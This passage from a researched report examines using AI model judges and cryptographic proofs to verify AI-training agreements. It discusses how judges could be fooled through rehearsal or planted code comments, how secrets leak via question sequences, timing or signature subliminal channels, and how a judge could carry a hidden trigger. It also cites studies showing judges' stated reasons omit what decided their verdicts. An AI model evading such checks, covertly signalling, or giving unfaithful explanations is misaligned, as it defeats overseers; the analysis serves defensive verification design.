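Testing can also come closer to the worst case. Duddu and He tested the secrecy of their system against attackers who knew its defences and adjusted their attacks to its responses. Parties could test a judge in the same way, by paying skilled people to hide violations from it and showing them its verdict after each attempt. The result would cover only the attacks those people thought of, but it would give the verifier a far better idea of its risk than a false-accept rate measured on violations that nobody tried to hide.

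### False accusations

Making a judge stricter can reduce its false-accept rate, but it also leads to more false accusations against honest developers. Suppose an agreement calls for 300 checks a day, and the judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of compliant cases. If everyone complies, there will be three false accusations a day on average, or about 1,100 a year.

Real violations would be hard to pick out among the false accusations. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a violation and the judge catches 92% of those. In 1,000 days, it will correctly report 276 violations and make 2,997 false accusations, so about eleven out of twelve accusations will be wrong. The verifier cannot open the files to find out which accusations are correct. After a few months, it may stop taking the reports seriously, which would help a prover who cheats.

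Using several judges reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a developer must satisfy three judges, each with an independent 1% false-alarm rate, false accusations rise from three a day to about nine. If an accusation requires all three to agree, false alarms become rare, but a cheat needs to fool only one judge. Both effects are smaller when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. A "cannot tell" verdict would spare some honest developers an accusation, but a developer could try to get one by deliberately making its code hard to follow, so the agreement has to specify what happens after such a verdict.

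A fallible checker also has to repeat its checks many times, and Zhang and colleagues work out exactly how many. In their example, an organiser checks randomly chosen requirements to confirm that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has 30 requirements and breaks at least one, each correctly executed check passes with a probability of at most 29/30. The organiser rejects the schedule at the first failure and accepts it after enough passes. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 1%, the organiser needs 136 passes.

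Suppose the organiser sometimes makes mistakes, which can fail a requirement that the schedule meets. With one mistake per 1,000 checks, a good schedule still has at least an 87% chance of acceptance. With one per 100, the organiser needs 138 passes, and the guaranteed chance falls to 25%. Asking many small questions is therefore a good idea only if the checker is very reliable on each one.

Proofs largely avoid false accusations. In the colouring protocol, a prover with a valid colouring passes every round. If the proof fits in a file, the developer can run the public verification program and fix any technical fault before sending the proof.

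An honest developer would like to rehearse with the model judge for the same reason. If the judge flags something harmless, the developer can rewrite the confusing code or add an explanation before the real audit. But a cheat can use rehearsals to find a version that passes. If each attempt has an independent 8% chance of passing, five rehearsals give the cheat a 34% chance of at least one pass, and fifty give more than 98%. The parties could allow a few rehearsals and log them all, or allow rehearsals only on invented files. Either would spare honest developers some false accusations, though fewer than unlimited practice would.

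## Whether the same evidence gives the same verdict

When a model judge accuses a developer of breaking promise B, the ban on training a model against its own reasoning, the developer will probably ask for a repeat of the audit. If the repeat clears the developer, neither side knows which verdict to believe. People would call a judge "reproducible" if this could not happen, but they use the word for at least four different properties:

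- A second run produces exactly the same output, bit for bit.
- A second run may produce different text, but it ends in the same verdict.
- The verdict stays the same when somebody asks the same question in other words.
- A later model that reads the same files reaches the same verdict.

A judge can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, it might produce identical text on every run but change its verdict when the prompt says "scoring code" instead of "reward function".

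Anyone who runs the public verification program on a stored zero-knowledge proof gets the same result every time, on any computer. This is because the program adds whole numbers modulo a prime, and their sum does not depend on the order of addition. If the developer makes the proof again, the new file will usually differ, because the proving program adds fresh random numbers to hide the developer's secrets. Both files prove the same claim and pass verification. Expressing the claim as a different circuit requires a new proof, but if the two circuits express the same condition, an honest developer can prove either one.

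### Why a model's output varies

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. In practice, the text often varies because of rounding.

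Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the next number above 1 is 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in two different orders:

(1 + 0.0016) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027 = 1

1 + (0.0016 + 0.0027) = 1 + 0.0043 = 1.0078125

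Each of the small numbers is less than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078125, so adding either to 1 gives 1 again. Their sum is more than half the gap, so adding it to 1 rounds up to 1.0078125.

A model's scores depend on billions of additions, which a chip divides among many small processors. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how other people's requests can change the order of these additions. Suppose the chip has two processors and has to add four numbers for each request. With one request, each processor adds two of the numbers, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor handles whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. Companies that run models for the public group requests that arrive at about the same time, so a stranger's request can change the last digits of someone else's scores.

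The order also depends on the type of chip, because the software multiplies matrices differently on each type. It can depend on how many chips share the model, too, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out.

Most of these differences are too small to change which token has the highest score, but sometimes two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have" instead. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the two texts diverge from there. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of a text typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had little in common after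 the first difference.

These differences affect a large share of outputs. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small models at temperature zero on three types of Nvidia chip. Depending on the model and the test, 31 to 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the chips. Final answers can also change. When Yuan and colleagues changed the chip type, the number of chips and the batch size, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics varied with a standard deviation of nine percentage points.

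When an AI judge chooses which files to open, two runs may also read different evidence, because the word that changes between them may be a search term or a file name. The judge in Rowstron's prototype made hundreds of requests for each codebase, and a difference in any one of them could have this effect.

### Fixing the order of addition

In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published routines that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that these routines slowed a model by 61.5%. It also describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted them and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. Over 50 trials, SGLang's ordinary mode gave up to 18 different outputs in a single test, while its new deterministic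 mode gave one output in every test.

Later measurements of how much repeatable output slows a system vary widely. Gond and colleagues found that throughput fell by 56% when just one of eleven simultaneous requests needed repeatable output, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74% with similar routines in another program, vLLM. Their method, which processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size, raised throughput by 15 to 324% over those routines. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that response time rose by about 1.8%. These figures come from different models, chips and workloads, so they do not show which method causes the smallest slowdown.

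A slowdown that would be unacceptable in a public service can be acceptable in an audit. If making the output repeatable cut the model's speed by 74%, Rowstron's longest audit would take about five and a half hours instead of 85 minutes. An audit can also run alone on its own machine, so no other requests can affect it.

Running alone does not remove every source of variation, however. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, give a stricter definition of determinism. Take any two runs with the same model, hardware and software settings, the same prompt and the same random state. For every position i in the output that both runs reach, the definition requires

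ℓᵢ = ℓ′ᵢ and yᵢ = y′ᵢ

where ℓᵢ and ℓ′ᵢ are the full sets of scores, compared bit for bit, and yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the chosen tokens. This must hold however the software splits up a long prompt and whether or not it reuses stored results from earlier calculations.

Qin and colleagues tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. With the model Llama3.1-8B, three of them passed every test. The fourth passed every batch test, but the scores it gave text while generating it matched the scores it gave the same text when reading it back in only 3 of 384 comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category. Such mismatches matter for a judge that reads many files, because the software keeps adding to a long record and reusing earlier calculations. Qin and colleagues' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They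 also produced a computer-checked proof that it meets the definition, assuming the compiler and the chip behave as expected.

That proof does not cover a change of chip. Cooper and colleagues made different chip types add numbers in the same order during the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation, using only operations whose exact result an international standard specifies. Across twelve combinations of model and test, only one problem produced different text on different chips, because of one nearly tied token, and its final answer stayed the same. Bit-for-bit repetition therefore looks like a solvable engineering problem, although the strictest results so far are for models much smaller than the best judges.

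### How often the verdict changes

Two runs can word their reasoning differently and still reach the same verdict. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two answers was better for 50 prompts, ten times each, at temperature zero. All ten runs agreed on 40 of the prompts. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed roughly a third of the time.

Other AI judges have been both more and less consistent. Biskupski and Kleber had 12 models judge their test items five times at temperature zero, and agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for every model. But in *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on one benchmark. The task probably explains much of the difference, since it is usually easier to tell whether an answer encourages violence than to choose between two decent answers.

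The parties could run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that a judge needs 11 runs on average to match the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability, but cases where the judge is less consistent need more. If each run independently gives the judge's usual verdict 80% of the time, a majority of 11 runs will match it 98.8% of the time. If each run gives it only 60% of the time, the majority will match it 75% of the time. The agreement also has to set the number of runs in advance, so that a party that dislikes the result can't ask for more.

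Changing how the evidence is presented can affect a model's verdict more than repeating the same question. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had models compare pairs of answers, then swapped their order. The table shows some of its results on the JudgeBench benchmark.

| Judge | Runs that matched the judge's own majority verdict | Pairs where swapping the order changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|
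| Qwen 3 8B | 98.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.6% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 2.0% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro each repeat their own verdicts at almost the same rate when given the same prompt again, but swapping the order of the answers changes Qwen's verdict about 18 times as often as Gemini's. Repeating a prompt therefore reveals little about how a judge would respond to an equivalent one.

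There is less evidence on the effect of rewording. Biskupski and Kleber found that the best prompt varied by model, but their prompts differed in how much guidance they gave as well as in wording. They leave a direct test, with differently phrased versions of the same input, to future work. Parties to an agreement could run such a test by writing ten versions of the question that both sides accept as equivalent and shuffling the order in which the judge receives the files. If the verdict depends on which version the judge receives, it would be more honest to report "cannot tell" than either answer.

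### Eighteen changed answers

Rowstron's control audits offer some evidence about code. He left the 21 codebases unchanged but swapped in an irrelevant paper, and 18 of the 63 answers (29%) to the three questions about the code itself changed. Six of the changes concerned completeness, four quality and eight cryptography, and 15 of the 21 codebases had at least one. Rowstron says these changes made up less than 20% of the answers, but this is true only if the total includes the 42 answers about whether the code matched the paper.

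The experiment does not show how often an identical audit would end differently. The verifier's program had a different paper when it planned its questions, so the auditor may have searched for different things and opened different files. Whether code is "complete" may also reasonably depend on what it is supposed to do. The eight changed answers about whether the cryptography is correct are the most worrying, because that should not depend on an unrelated paper. For four codebases, the answer went from "no" to "yes".

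Some or all of the changes could be ordinary variation between runs. To find out, somebody would have to repeat each audit several times with the right paper and several times with the wrong one. Rowstron thinks the changed answers were the closest to borderline, and suggests having the system report a probability for each possible answer. That would at least warn the verifier when a verdict might easily have been different.

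### Repeating a mistake

A deterministic judge can be wrong every time. As an extreme example, Qin and colleagues note that a system that returns the same meaningless token for every prompt fully meets their definition.

Qwen 3 8B, a real judge, has the same problem. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs. If one answer in each pair is better, one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong. At least 18% of its verdicts across the two orders were therefore wrong, even though it almost always repeated its verdict when the order stayed the same.

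When two verdicts differ, both may also be wrong. Rowstron's system called the cryptography in NanoFlow incorrect in the first audit and correct in the second, although the coding tool had found no cryptography there.

Proofs have this weakness too, since a forged proof that passes once will pass every time anyone checks it.

Exact repetition can even help a developer that rehearses a cheat on its own copy of the judge, because the real audit is then certain to give the same verdict. The parties can make rehearsal less useful by leaving some randomness in the judge and choosing late the seed, a number from which software derives all its random choices. SGLang, for instance, uses the seed to calculate a small amount of noise for each token's score, adds it and picks the token with the highest total, so the same seed and input always give the same token.

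Before the audit, each side would commit to a random number. The developer would then commit to its files, and both sides would reveal their numbers and add them to get the seed. The developer could not have rehearsed with that seed, but anyone with the files could repeat the run later. This helps only if the verdict varies with the seed, so it doesn't protect against files that fool the judge almost every time.

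### What the agreement has to fix

For a verdict to be repeatable, the agreement must specify the judge's weights, usually by their hash, and the exact prompt. It must also fix the number format, software version, type and number of chips, temperature, method for choosing the seed, and any limit on how long the judge may reason. If the judge explores a codebase, file listings and searches must also return the same results each time. In Rowstron's design, the prover's program runs the search, so an update to its search index could lead the judge to different files.

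Some settings are easy to miss. For example, the standard template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that when their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone could change the output for up to 37.6% of problems, which at first looked like a difference between chips. It is safer to record the complete input that reaches the model, including any text the software adds.

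All of this is useful only while somebody can still run the model. Rowstron used a preview version of a Gemini model on Google's servers, so outsiders cannot repeat his audits once Google withdraws it. With an open model, both sides can store the weights and software, and perhaps some spare chips. Cooper and colleagues also describe a program called Hawkeye, which reproduces the arithmetic of certain Nvidia chips on ordinary processors at roughly a tenth of the speed. Such a program could let the parties repeat an old audit after the original chips have failed.

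Eventually the parties will want a better judge, which will disagree with the old one about some cases. Before switching, they could run both models on the invented cases from their negotiations and examine every verdict that changed. They also need a rule for files that the old judge approved. Suppose the old judge accepted a filter that discards certain training transcripts, and the new judge classifies the same filter as a violation. The developer relied on the first verdict, so it would be fairer to apply the new interpretation only to future training. If the new judge instead finds hidden code that the old one missed, the developer has no such excuse, and the agreement should allow the verifier to reopen the case.

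## What can be audited afterwards and what leaks

Years after an audit, a court or a new government may want to know how the parties reached their result. If the developer supplied a zero-knowledge proof, an outsider can, without the developer's help, read the circuit's source code to see whether it expresses the agreed rule, confirm that the proof refers to the hash the developer published, and run the verification program.

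The proof doesn't explain why the developer passed, though. A valid proof for promise A, the cap of 10^25 operations per training run, shows that every run stayed under the limit, but not which run came closest. With a rule this exact, few people will need to know more. An explanation matters more when the developer fails to produce a proof, because outsiders can't tell whether it broke the rule or wrote compliant code that the checker couldn't handle.

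A model judge can explain its verdict. For promise B, the ban on training a model against its own reasoning, it might report that line 212 of `grade.py` passes the whole transcript to the scoring program. This explanation would be useful to a court, but also to a competitor, because it describes how the developer trains its models.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A judge's explanation may also leave out what decided the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six model judges to choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. They attached invented labels to the texts, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and swapped them. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first of two creative texts 71 percentage points more often when that text was labeled 2025 rather than 1950, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. When comparing factual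 answers, two open models mentioned the dates in about half of their reasons, but the labels still shifted their choices by 32 and 37 points.

These models are fairly old, and the required format put the verdict before the reason, so the reason cannot have helped produce the verdict.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models that reason at length before answering are generally more faithful, though still not entirely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models of this kind on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding hints that pointed to a particular answer. Among the 10,276 cases where the hint influenced the answer, the share in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In an earlier test with the same six types of hint, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7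 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Such rates depend on the counting method, as three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also compared the models' working with their answers to the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the answers. An audit record should therefore include the judge's full working, because its final explanation may omit a factor that affected the judgment.

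Even the model's written reasoning does not always show how it decided. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can go on writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, but also that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Auditing a large codebase is probably such a task, since the judge has to keep track of what it found in hundreds of files.

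Requiring judges to record evidence before scoring can also help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges take notes on each text, citing passages as evidence, and then locked the notes. The judges scored the texts from the notes alone and ranked them by score. In tests on 1,000 summaries, misleading labels affected both the verdicts and the explanations much less than when the judges chose without these steps.

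Notes like these are most useful for checking accusations. If a judge cites line 212 as evidence of a violation, anyone with permission to open the file can check that line, and it hardly matters whether the line was what persuaded the judge. When the judge finds nothing wrong, it has no such line to cite, so a later auditor needs a reliable record of where it looked.

### A record that only the prover can open

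Rowstron's prototype for auditing code creates such a record with a chain of hashes:

1. The prover's program hashes its list of file hashes, which fixes the contents of every file. It also signs a ticket containing a random number, the time, and limits on how many questions the verifier may ask and how many requests the auditor (the model judge) may make for each one. The chain starts with H₀, a hash of the file list's hash and the ticket.
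2. Whenever the auditor requests a file or a search and receives a reply, both programs compute Hᵢ = Hash(Hᵢ₋₁, requestᵢ, replyᵢ). They sign the chain as it grows.
3. When the auditor answers a question, the prover's program signs the latest hash together with the verdict. The auditor then signs that signature together with the question. The result is a public certificate, which the verifier keeps.
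4. At the end, the auditor compiles a full report with every request, every reply and the reasons for each answer. It encrypts the report with the prover's public key and sends it to both sides, but only the prover can open it.

Each hash depends on all the earlier ones. If someone later alters the reply to request 17, H₁₇ and every hash after it change. One of the audits involved 1,046 requests, and a single 256-bit hash is enough to detect a change to any of them.

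The encrypted report mainly serves the prover. Rowstron expects the audited party to open it when it needs to show, for instance in court, how the auditor reached its conclusion. A developer would want to open the report to rebut a false accusation, but not if it had deceived the judge, and the verifier cannot read its own copy. The developer could also refuse to open the report, lose the key, or claim to have lost it. It would have trouble passing off a doctored transcript, because the requests and replies would have to reproduce the hash it signed.

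A company can also hide whole audits. It might commission ten and show its investors only three clean certificates. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that runs safety tests in sealed hardware and publishes the results to a public registry, where users can check them. If the registry also numbered every audit before it began, a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing result.

An agreement can give the verifier more power over the record. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes a design for rival states in which the verifier stores hashes of the prover's data-centre traffic. At any later date, the verifier can pick some of these hashes at random, and the prover must then enter the matching data into a sealed environment on its own premises or fail the challenge. The same rule could require the prover to decrypt the encrypted report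 inside a sealed system, where a newer judge could read the old judge's reasons and release only a verdict on them.

The parties could also keep the key from the prover. In *Auditor in a box*, a 2026 proposal for running a model judge in sealed hardware, an AI company stores customers' conversations in encrypted form, and only the hardware has the key. If the auditor encrypted its report this way, the verifier's copy would remain useful even if the prover refused to cooperate. But the proposal ties the key to one chip and one version of the program, so the parties would need a backup that neither could use alone.

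### Eighty bits per session

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that its claim is true, but a series of proofs can reveal a lot. Suppose the verifier may choose the limit in promise A. It could ask for a proof that the largest run used fewer than 10^25 operations, then fewer than 5 × 10^24, and keep halving the range depending on whether the developer can provide each proof. After 20 rounds, it would know the figure to within about a millionth of the original range. The agreement can prevent this by fixing the claims in advance.

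A model judge that accepts free-form questions is harder to restrict. Rowstron points out that a verifier could ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then ask about the next bit, and continue until it has the whole key. He therefore limits the number of questions. With four possible answers and 40 questions, there are 4^40 possible sequences of answers, so a session reveals at most

40 × log₂(4) = 80 bits

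After losing 80 bits, a 256-bit encryption key still has 2^176 possible values, far too many to try. But the 80-bit limit applies to each session separately, so four sessions could leak 320 bits, enough for the whole key. The auditor would not notice, because it erases its memory after each session to prevent attacks from carrying over to the next. Someone else has to count the sessions, and the prover is a good choice because it issues the ticket for each one.

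A verifier has to use a code to get two bits from one answer. It might tell the auditor to answer "true" if the next two bits are 00, "false" for 01, "unsure" for 10 and "error" for 11. If the auditor refuses and answers only plain true-or-false questions, the verifier gets one bit per answer and needs seven sessions. The limit also depends on how many questions a real audit takes. One of Rowstron's audits used 54 questions, which would allow 108 bits if they were all asked in one session.

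Such a limit protects model weights very well. A small model with seven billion 16-bit weights contains 112 billion bits, so copying it at 80 bits a session would take 1.4 billion sessions. But a secret can be as short as one bit, such as whether a developer has adopted a particular training method, and a competitor might pay a great deal for it.

The parties therefore also need to restrict what the questions are about. Rowstron suggests that the prover could approve each question before the auditor sees it. In *Auditor in a box*, both parties sign a plan that states which questions are in scope, and a model inside the sealed hardware rejects any others before they run. In a related paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, any change to the scope requires new signatures from both sides. The model that checks the scope may make mistakes,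 so ordinary code also limits the output, to as little as one bit per run.

For promise B, the verifier may only need to ask regularly whether the developer kept the promise. A verdict of "compliant", "violation" or "cannot tell" reveals at most log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits. Quarterly audits for ten years would reveal at most about 63 bits, and much less if nearly all the verdicts were the same.

These figures cover only the words of the answer, but its timing can also carry information. If the verifier can distinguish 16 response times, each answer can carry four more bits, and the limit for 40 questions rises from 80 bits to 240. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. Forty questions would then take over 13 hours, compared with 85 minutes for his longest audit. Cankaya would instead release results in batches or at random times.

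Deliberate failures can leak information too. In Cankaya's design, each side has its own device in the sealed environment, and nothing leaves unless the devices agree. A dishonest verifier could program its device to give a wrong result whenever a certain secret bit is 1. The devices would then disagree, and the verifier would learn the bit from the missing result. Cankaya proposes an agreed budget for faults, beyond which the other side becomes suspicious. The budget can't be zero because it has to allow for honest faults.

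### Verdicts that carry a second message

Researchers found a similar problem in early plans for verifying nuclear treaties. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, considers messages that the host of monitoring equipment must be able to read, to check that they contain only the agreed information. The sender therefore gives the host the decryption key. But if two different encrypted messages decrypt to the same text, the sender can use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, and the host will find nothing wrong with the text.

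A digital signature can hide much more. In the ElGamal signature scheme, the signer has a secret key u and picks a new random number r for each message m. The signature consists of x, which the signer computes from r, and y, which satisfies

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

where p is a public prime. Anyone can check the signature without knowing u or r. But an accomplice who knows u can recover r:

r = (m − ux) / y (mod p − 1)

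A dishonest signer can therefore replace the random number with a secret message, and the signature will still be valid. With a 2,048-bit prime, the signature on the word "compliant" could carry a 256-bit key, and a filter that checks only the word would let it through. Rowstron publishes the auditor's program, so both parties can check how it signs. As a further precaution, a separate device that never sees the confidential files could sign the verdict.

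The parties cannot check a model's weights in the same way. Suppose the verifier supplies an AI judge and keeps its weights secret so that the developer cannot practice against it. The verifier could have trained the judge to report a violation whenever it detects a certain new technique. The accusation might fail on appeal, but the verifier would already know that the developer uses the technique. Publishing the weights would let the developer test for this, though tests could miss a rare trigger.

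One safeguard would be a panel of five models from five companies in different countries, with a gate that releases only the verdict that at least three of them support. If the honest models agree with each other, a false signal would need three dishonest ones. Two could be enough if the three honest models split two to one, because the dishonest models could side with the minority and reverse the result. The gate must also hide the vote count, because otherwise a single dishonest model could send the verifier a signal by dissenting.

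Even a completely dishonest panel can leak only one or two bits of information per verdict, as long as the gate removes every other channel. A developer might accept that risk in return for a judge that nobody, including the developer and its allies, can rehearse against.

### Appealing a verdict

A falsely accused developer needs a way to contest the accusation without opening its files. *Auditor in a box* gives the accused party a fixed period to submit evidence, which the judge examines inside the sealed system under prompts that both sides have signed. The party can make a minimal change to its data that removes the flag, such as correcting a typo that the judge misread. It can instead propose another question whose answer would explain the flag, such as whether a public figure's name is really the internal name of a product.

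Suppose the judge reports a violation of promise B because a reward function reads a variable called `notes`, which actually contains comments from human graders. The developer could ask the judge to trace where the notes come from. This kind of appeal should work well when the judge was missing a fact. But a judge that misunderstands the code may keep misunderstanding it however many facts it receives, and then only a different model or a person could settle the matter. *Auditor in a box* therefore seems too optimistic when it argues that an accused party has exonerating evidence exactly when the flag was wrong.

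A cheat may also try to edit its files until the flag disappears, so the sealed system records every rejected query and every appeal, with its outcome, in a public ledger that nobody can alter. When an appeal succeeds, a model adds a brief explanation, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." A series of failures suggests cheating, because an honest party should need only an occasional correction that works the first time.

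However, the ledger won't expose a cheat who practises in private. The judge in this proposal is an open model, so the cheat can test appeals on its own copy and then file one that succeeds. The short explanations could also leak information. Five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry up to 66 bits, almost as much as one of Rowstron's 40-question sessions.

Appeals cannot correct a pass that the judge should not have granted, because only a flagged party can appeal. A developer that benefits from a wrongful pass will not complain, and the verifier has no way of knowing that it should. To reduce wrongful passes, *Auditor in a box* recommends making the judge more sensitive, since appeals can clear up the extra false alarms. A more sensitive judge would catch more ordinary violations, but a developer that tests its files on a copy of the judge can test them on the more sensitive version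 too.

To correct wrongful passes, the verifier needs the right to reopen past audits. For example, it could pick a tenth of them at random and have a different model examine the same committed files. At the error rate and correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured, a second leading model would catch about 40% of the violations the first missed, so each wrongful pass would have about a 4% chance of exposure. This would hardly deter a developer that cheats once. A developer that relied on 50 wrongful passes would have about an 87% chance of at least one exposure, assuming the checks are independent and the developer did not prepare its files to fool both models. Every reopened audit would also use up part of the leakage limit.

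Reopening a proof is simpler. If somebody discovers that the circuit lacked a constraint, the verifier can ask for a new proof about the same committed files, using a corrected circuit. The developer can supply one if it kept the rule and the files.

People can also look for what the judge missed. *Auditor in a box* describes an independent evaluator who gets access to a developer's data and part of its code, decides which questions are worth asking, and turns them into automatic checks that might release one bit a week. One of its example questions is whether the developer trains on the model's chain of thought, which is close to promise B. The evaluator returns from time to time to confirm that the checks are still connected to the real training system. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, set a precedent for this kind of inside access by sending a specialist into Anthropic to look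 for weaknesses. Rival states would be less likely to agree to it, because the evaluator would remember what she saw.

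## Proving that the agreed model produced the verdict

When a developer runs the model judge on its own computers, it doesn't have to share its files, but the verifier has little reason to believe the result. The developer could have used a weaker model, reworded the prompt or typed "compliant" itself. A proof of inference can rule this out by proving cryptographically that a given output came from running a committed model on committed input. The equations in the proof only describe how the judge runs, so nobody has to write promise B, the ban on training a model against its own reasoning, as an equation.

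### The combined claim

Suppose the developer has published a commitment c to its files. The parties have also agreed on a model M, a prompt p and a seed s for the model's random choices. The developer then proves this claim:

"I know data D matching commitment c such that model M, with prompt p and seed s, outputs verdict y on D."

In symbols, the developer shows that it knows D and a secret random number ρ with

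Commit(D, ρ) = c and M(p, D, s) = y

The verifier has c, p, s, y and a hash of the model's weights, but never sees D. Apart from the tiny soundness error, a valid proof rules out a different model, a changed prompt, files other than the committed ones, and a verdict altered afterwards. A fresh seed for each audit also stops the developer from reusing a proof from an earlier audit.

The proof does not show that y is right. The developer can produce a valid proof of a wrong verdict if the judge misses a violation, if a comment in the code tricks the judge into answering "compliant", or if the developer left out the incriminating files before making the commitment. If a judge misses violations as often as the best system of Liu and colleagues missed discrepancies in code, the verifier would still miss about one violation in five, even with a proof whose soundness error is 2^-103.

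Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists checks on AI pacing requirements among the possible uses of these proofs. Most existing systems, however, are for chatbot customers, who know the text but not the weights and want to check that the company ran the model it advertised. In an audit with an open model, both sides have the weights and only the developer has the text.

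The mathematics works either way, but an audit needs extra steps in the proof. The proof has to recompute the commitment to D. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) measured 2.8 microseconds to prove one step of a standard hash function, and each step covers 64 bytes. At that rate, a codebase of 39,000 tokens (roughly 150 kilobytes) would add well under a second to the proving time. The proof must also show that the text was split into tokens correctly, unless the developer commits to the tokens themselves.

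### How a proof covers a language model

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime, while a model's weights are mostly fractions. Designers therefore choose a step size Δ, divide each weight by it and round. With b bits per number, a common choice is

Δ = (largest absolute value) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

If the largest weight is 0.5 and b is 8, the step is 0.5/127 = 0.00394. A weight of 0.2 becomes 51, which stands for 0.2008.

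The totals must stay below the prime, or they will wrap around. This leaves little room in Sable, whose prime is just under 2^31. Adding 2^15 products of eight-bit numbers can already reach 2^29, so Solberg proves a limit for every step.

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a sum of products. For example, the lists (3, 5) and (2, 4) give 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The sum-check protocol lets a verifier confirm such a sum without recalculating it.

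1. The prover draws a line through each list. The line a(t) = 3 + 2t gives 3 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1, and w(t) = 2 + 2t does the same for 2 and 4.
2. It multiplies the lines and sends the result, g(t) = 6 + 10t + 4t².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
4. The verifier picks a random t, such as 10, and computes g(10) = 506. The prover opens a(10) = 23 and w(10) = 22 from its commitments, and the verifier checks that 23 × 22 = 506.

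A prover who claims the sum is 27 has to send a different quadratic to pass step 3. Two different quadratics agree at most at two points. Sable draws t from about 2^124 possible values, so the false quadratic passes step 4 with probability at most 2^-123.

For longer lists, each round halves the number of terms, so 4,096 products take 12 rounds. A further random choice combines all the entries of a matrix product into one sum, so a single sum-check covers the whole multiplication.

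The quadratics reveal something about the lists, so this protocol is not yet zero-knowledge. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the prover send commitments to the polynomials instead. The prover then gives a second, much smaller proof that the hidden polynomials would pass the verifier's checks.

Other functions need different methods. For the exponentials a model uses to weigh tokens against each other, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in a published table. A square root is easier to check than to calculate. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025), the prover supplies a whole number r, and the circuit checks that r² is at most the original number and that (r + 1)² is greater. For 30, the answer is 5, because 25 ≤ 30 < 36.

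A large model looks up so many values that the counting can fail. Processing a text of 16,384 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, takes about 700 billion lookups. The standard method counts lookups modulo the prime, which in Sable is about 2.1 billion, so a false pair that appeared exactly that many times would count as zero. Sable prevents this by splitting the lookups into batches of at most 2^30.

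### The rounded model has to be the judge

The proof covers the rounded model, which gives the same output on every chip because it adds only whole numbers. The parties therefore no longer have to control batch sizes or keep old hardware to repeat a verdict.

But the rounded model differs slightly from the one people tested before. When Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on Wikipedia text, their most likely next tokens matched at 86.3% of positions. Scores on standard tests changed much less. For two models from the newer Qwen3 family, rounding changed scores by at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

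Neither comparison shows how many violations in training code the rounded model would miss. The parties therefore have to measure the rounded model's false-accept rate with the prompts they will use in the audit.

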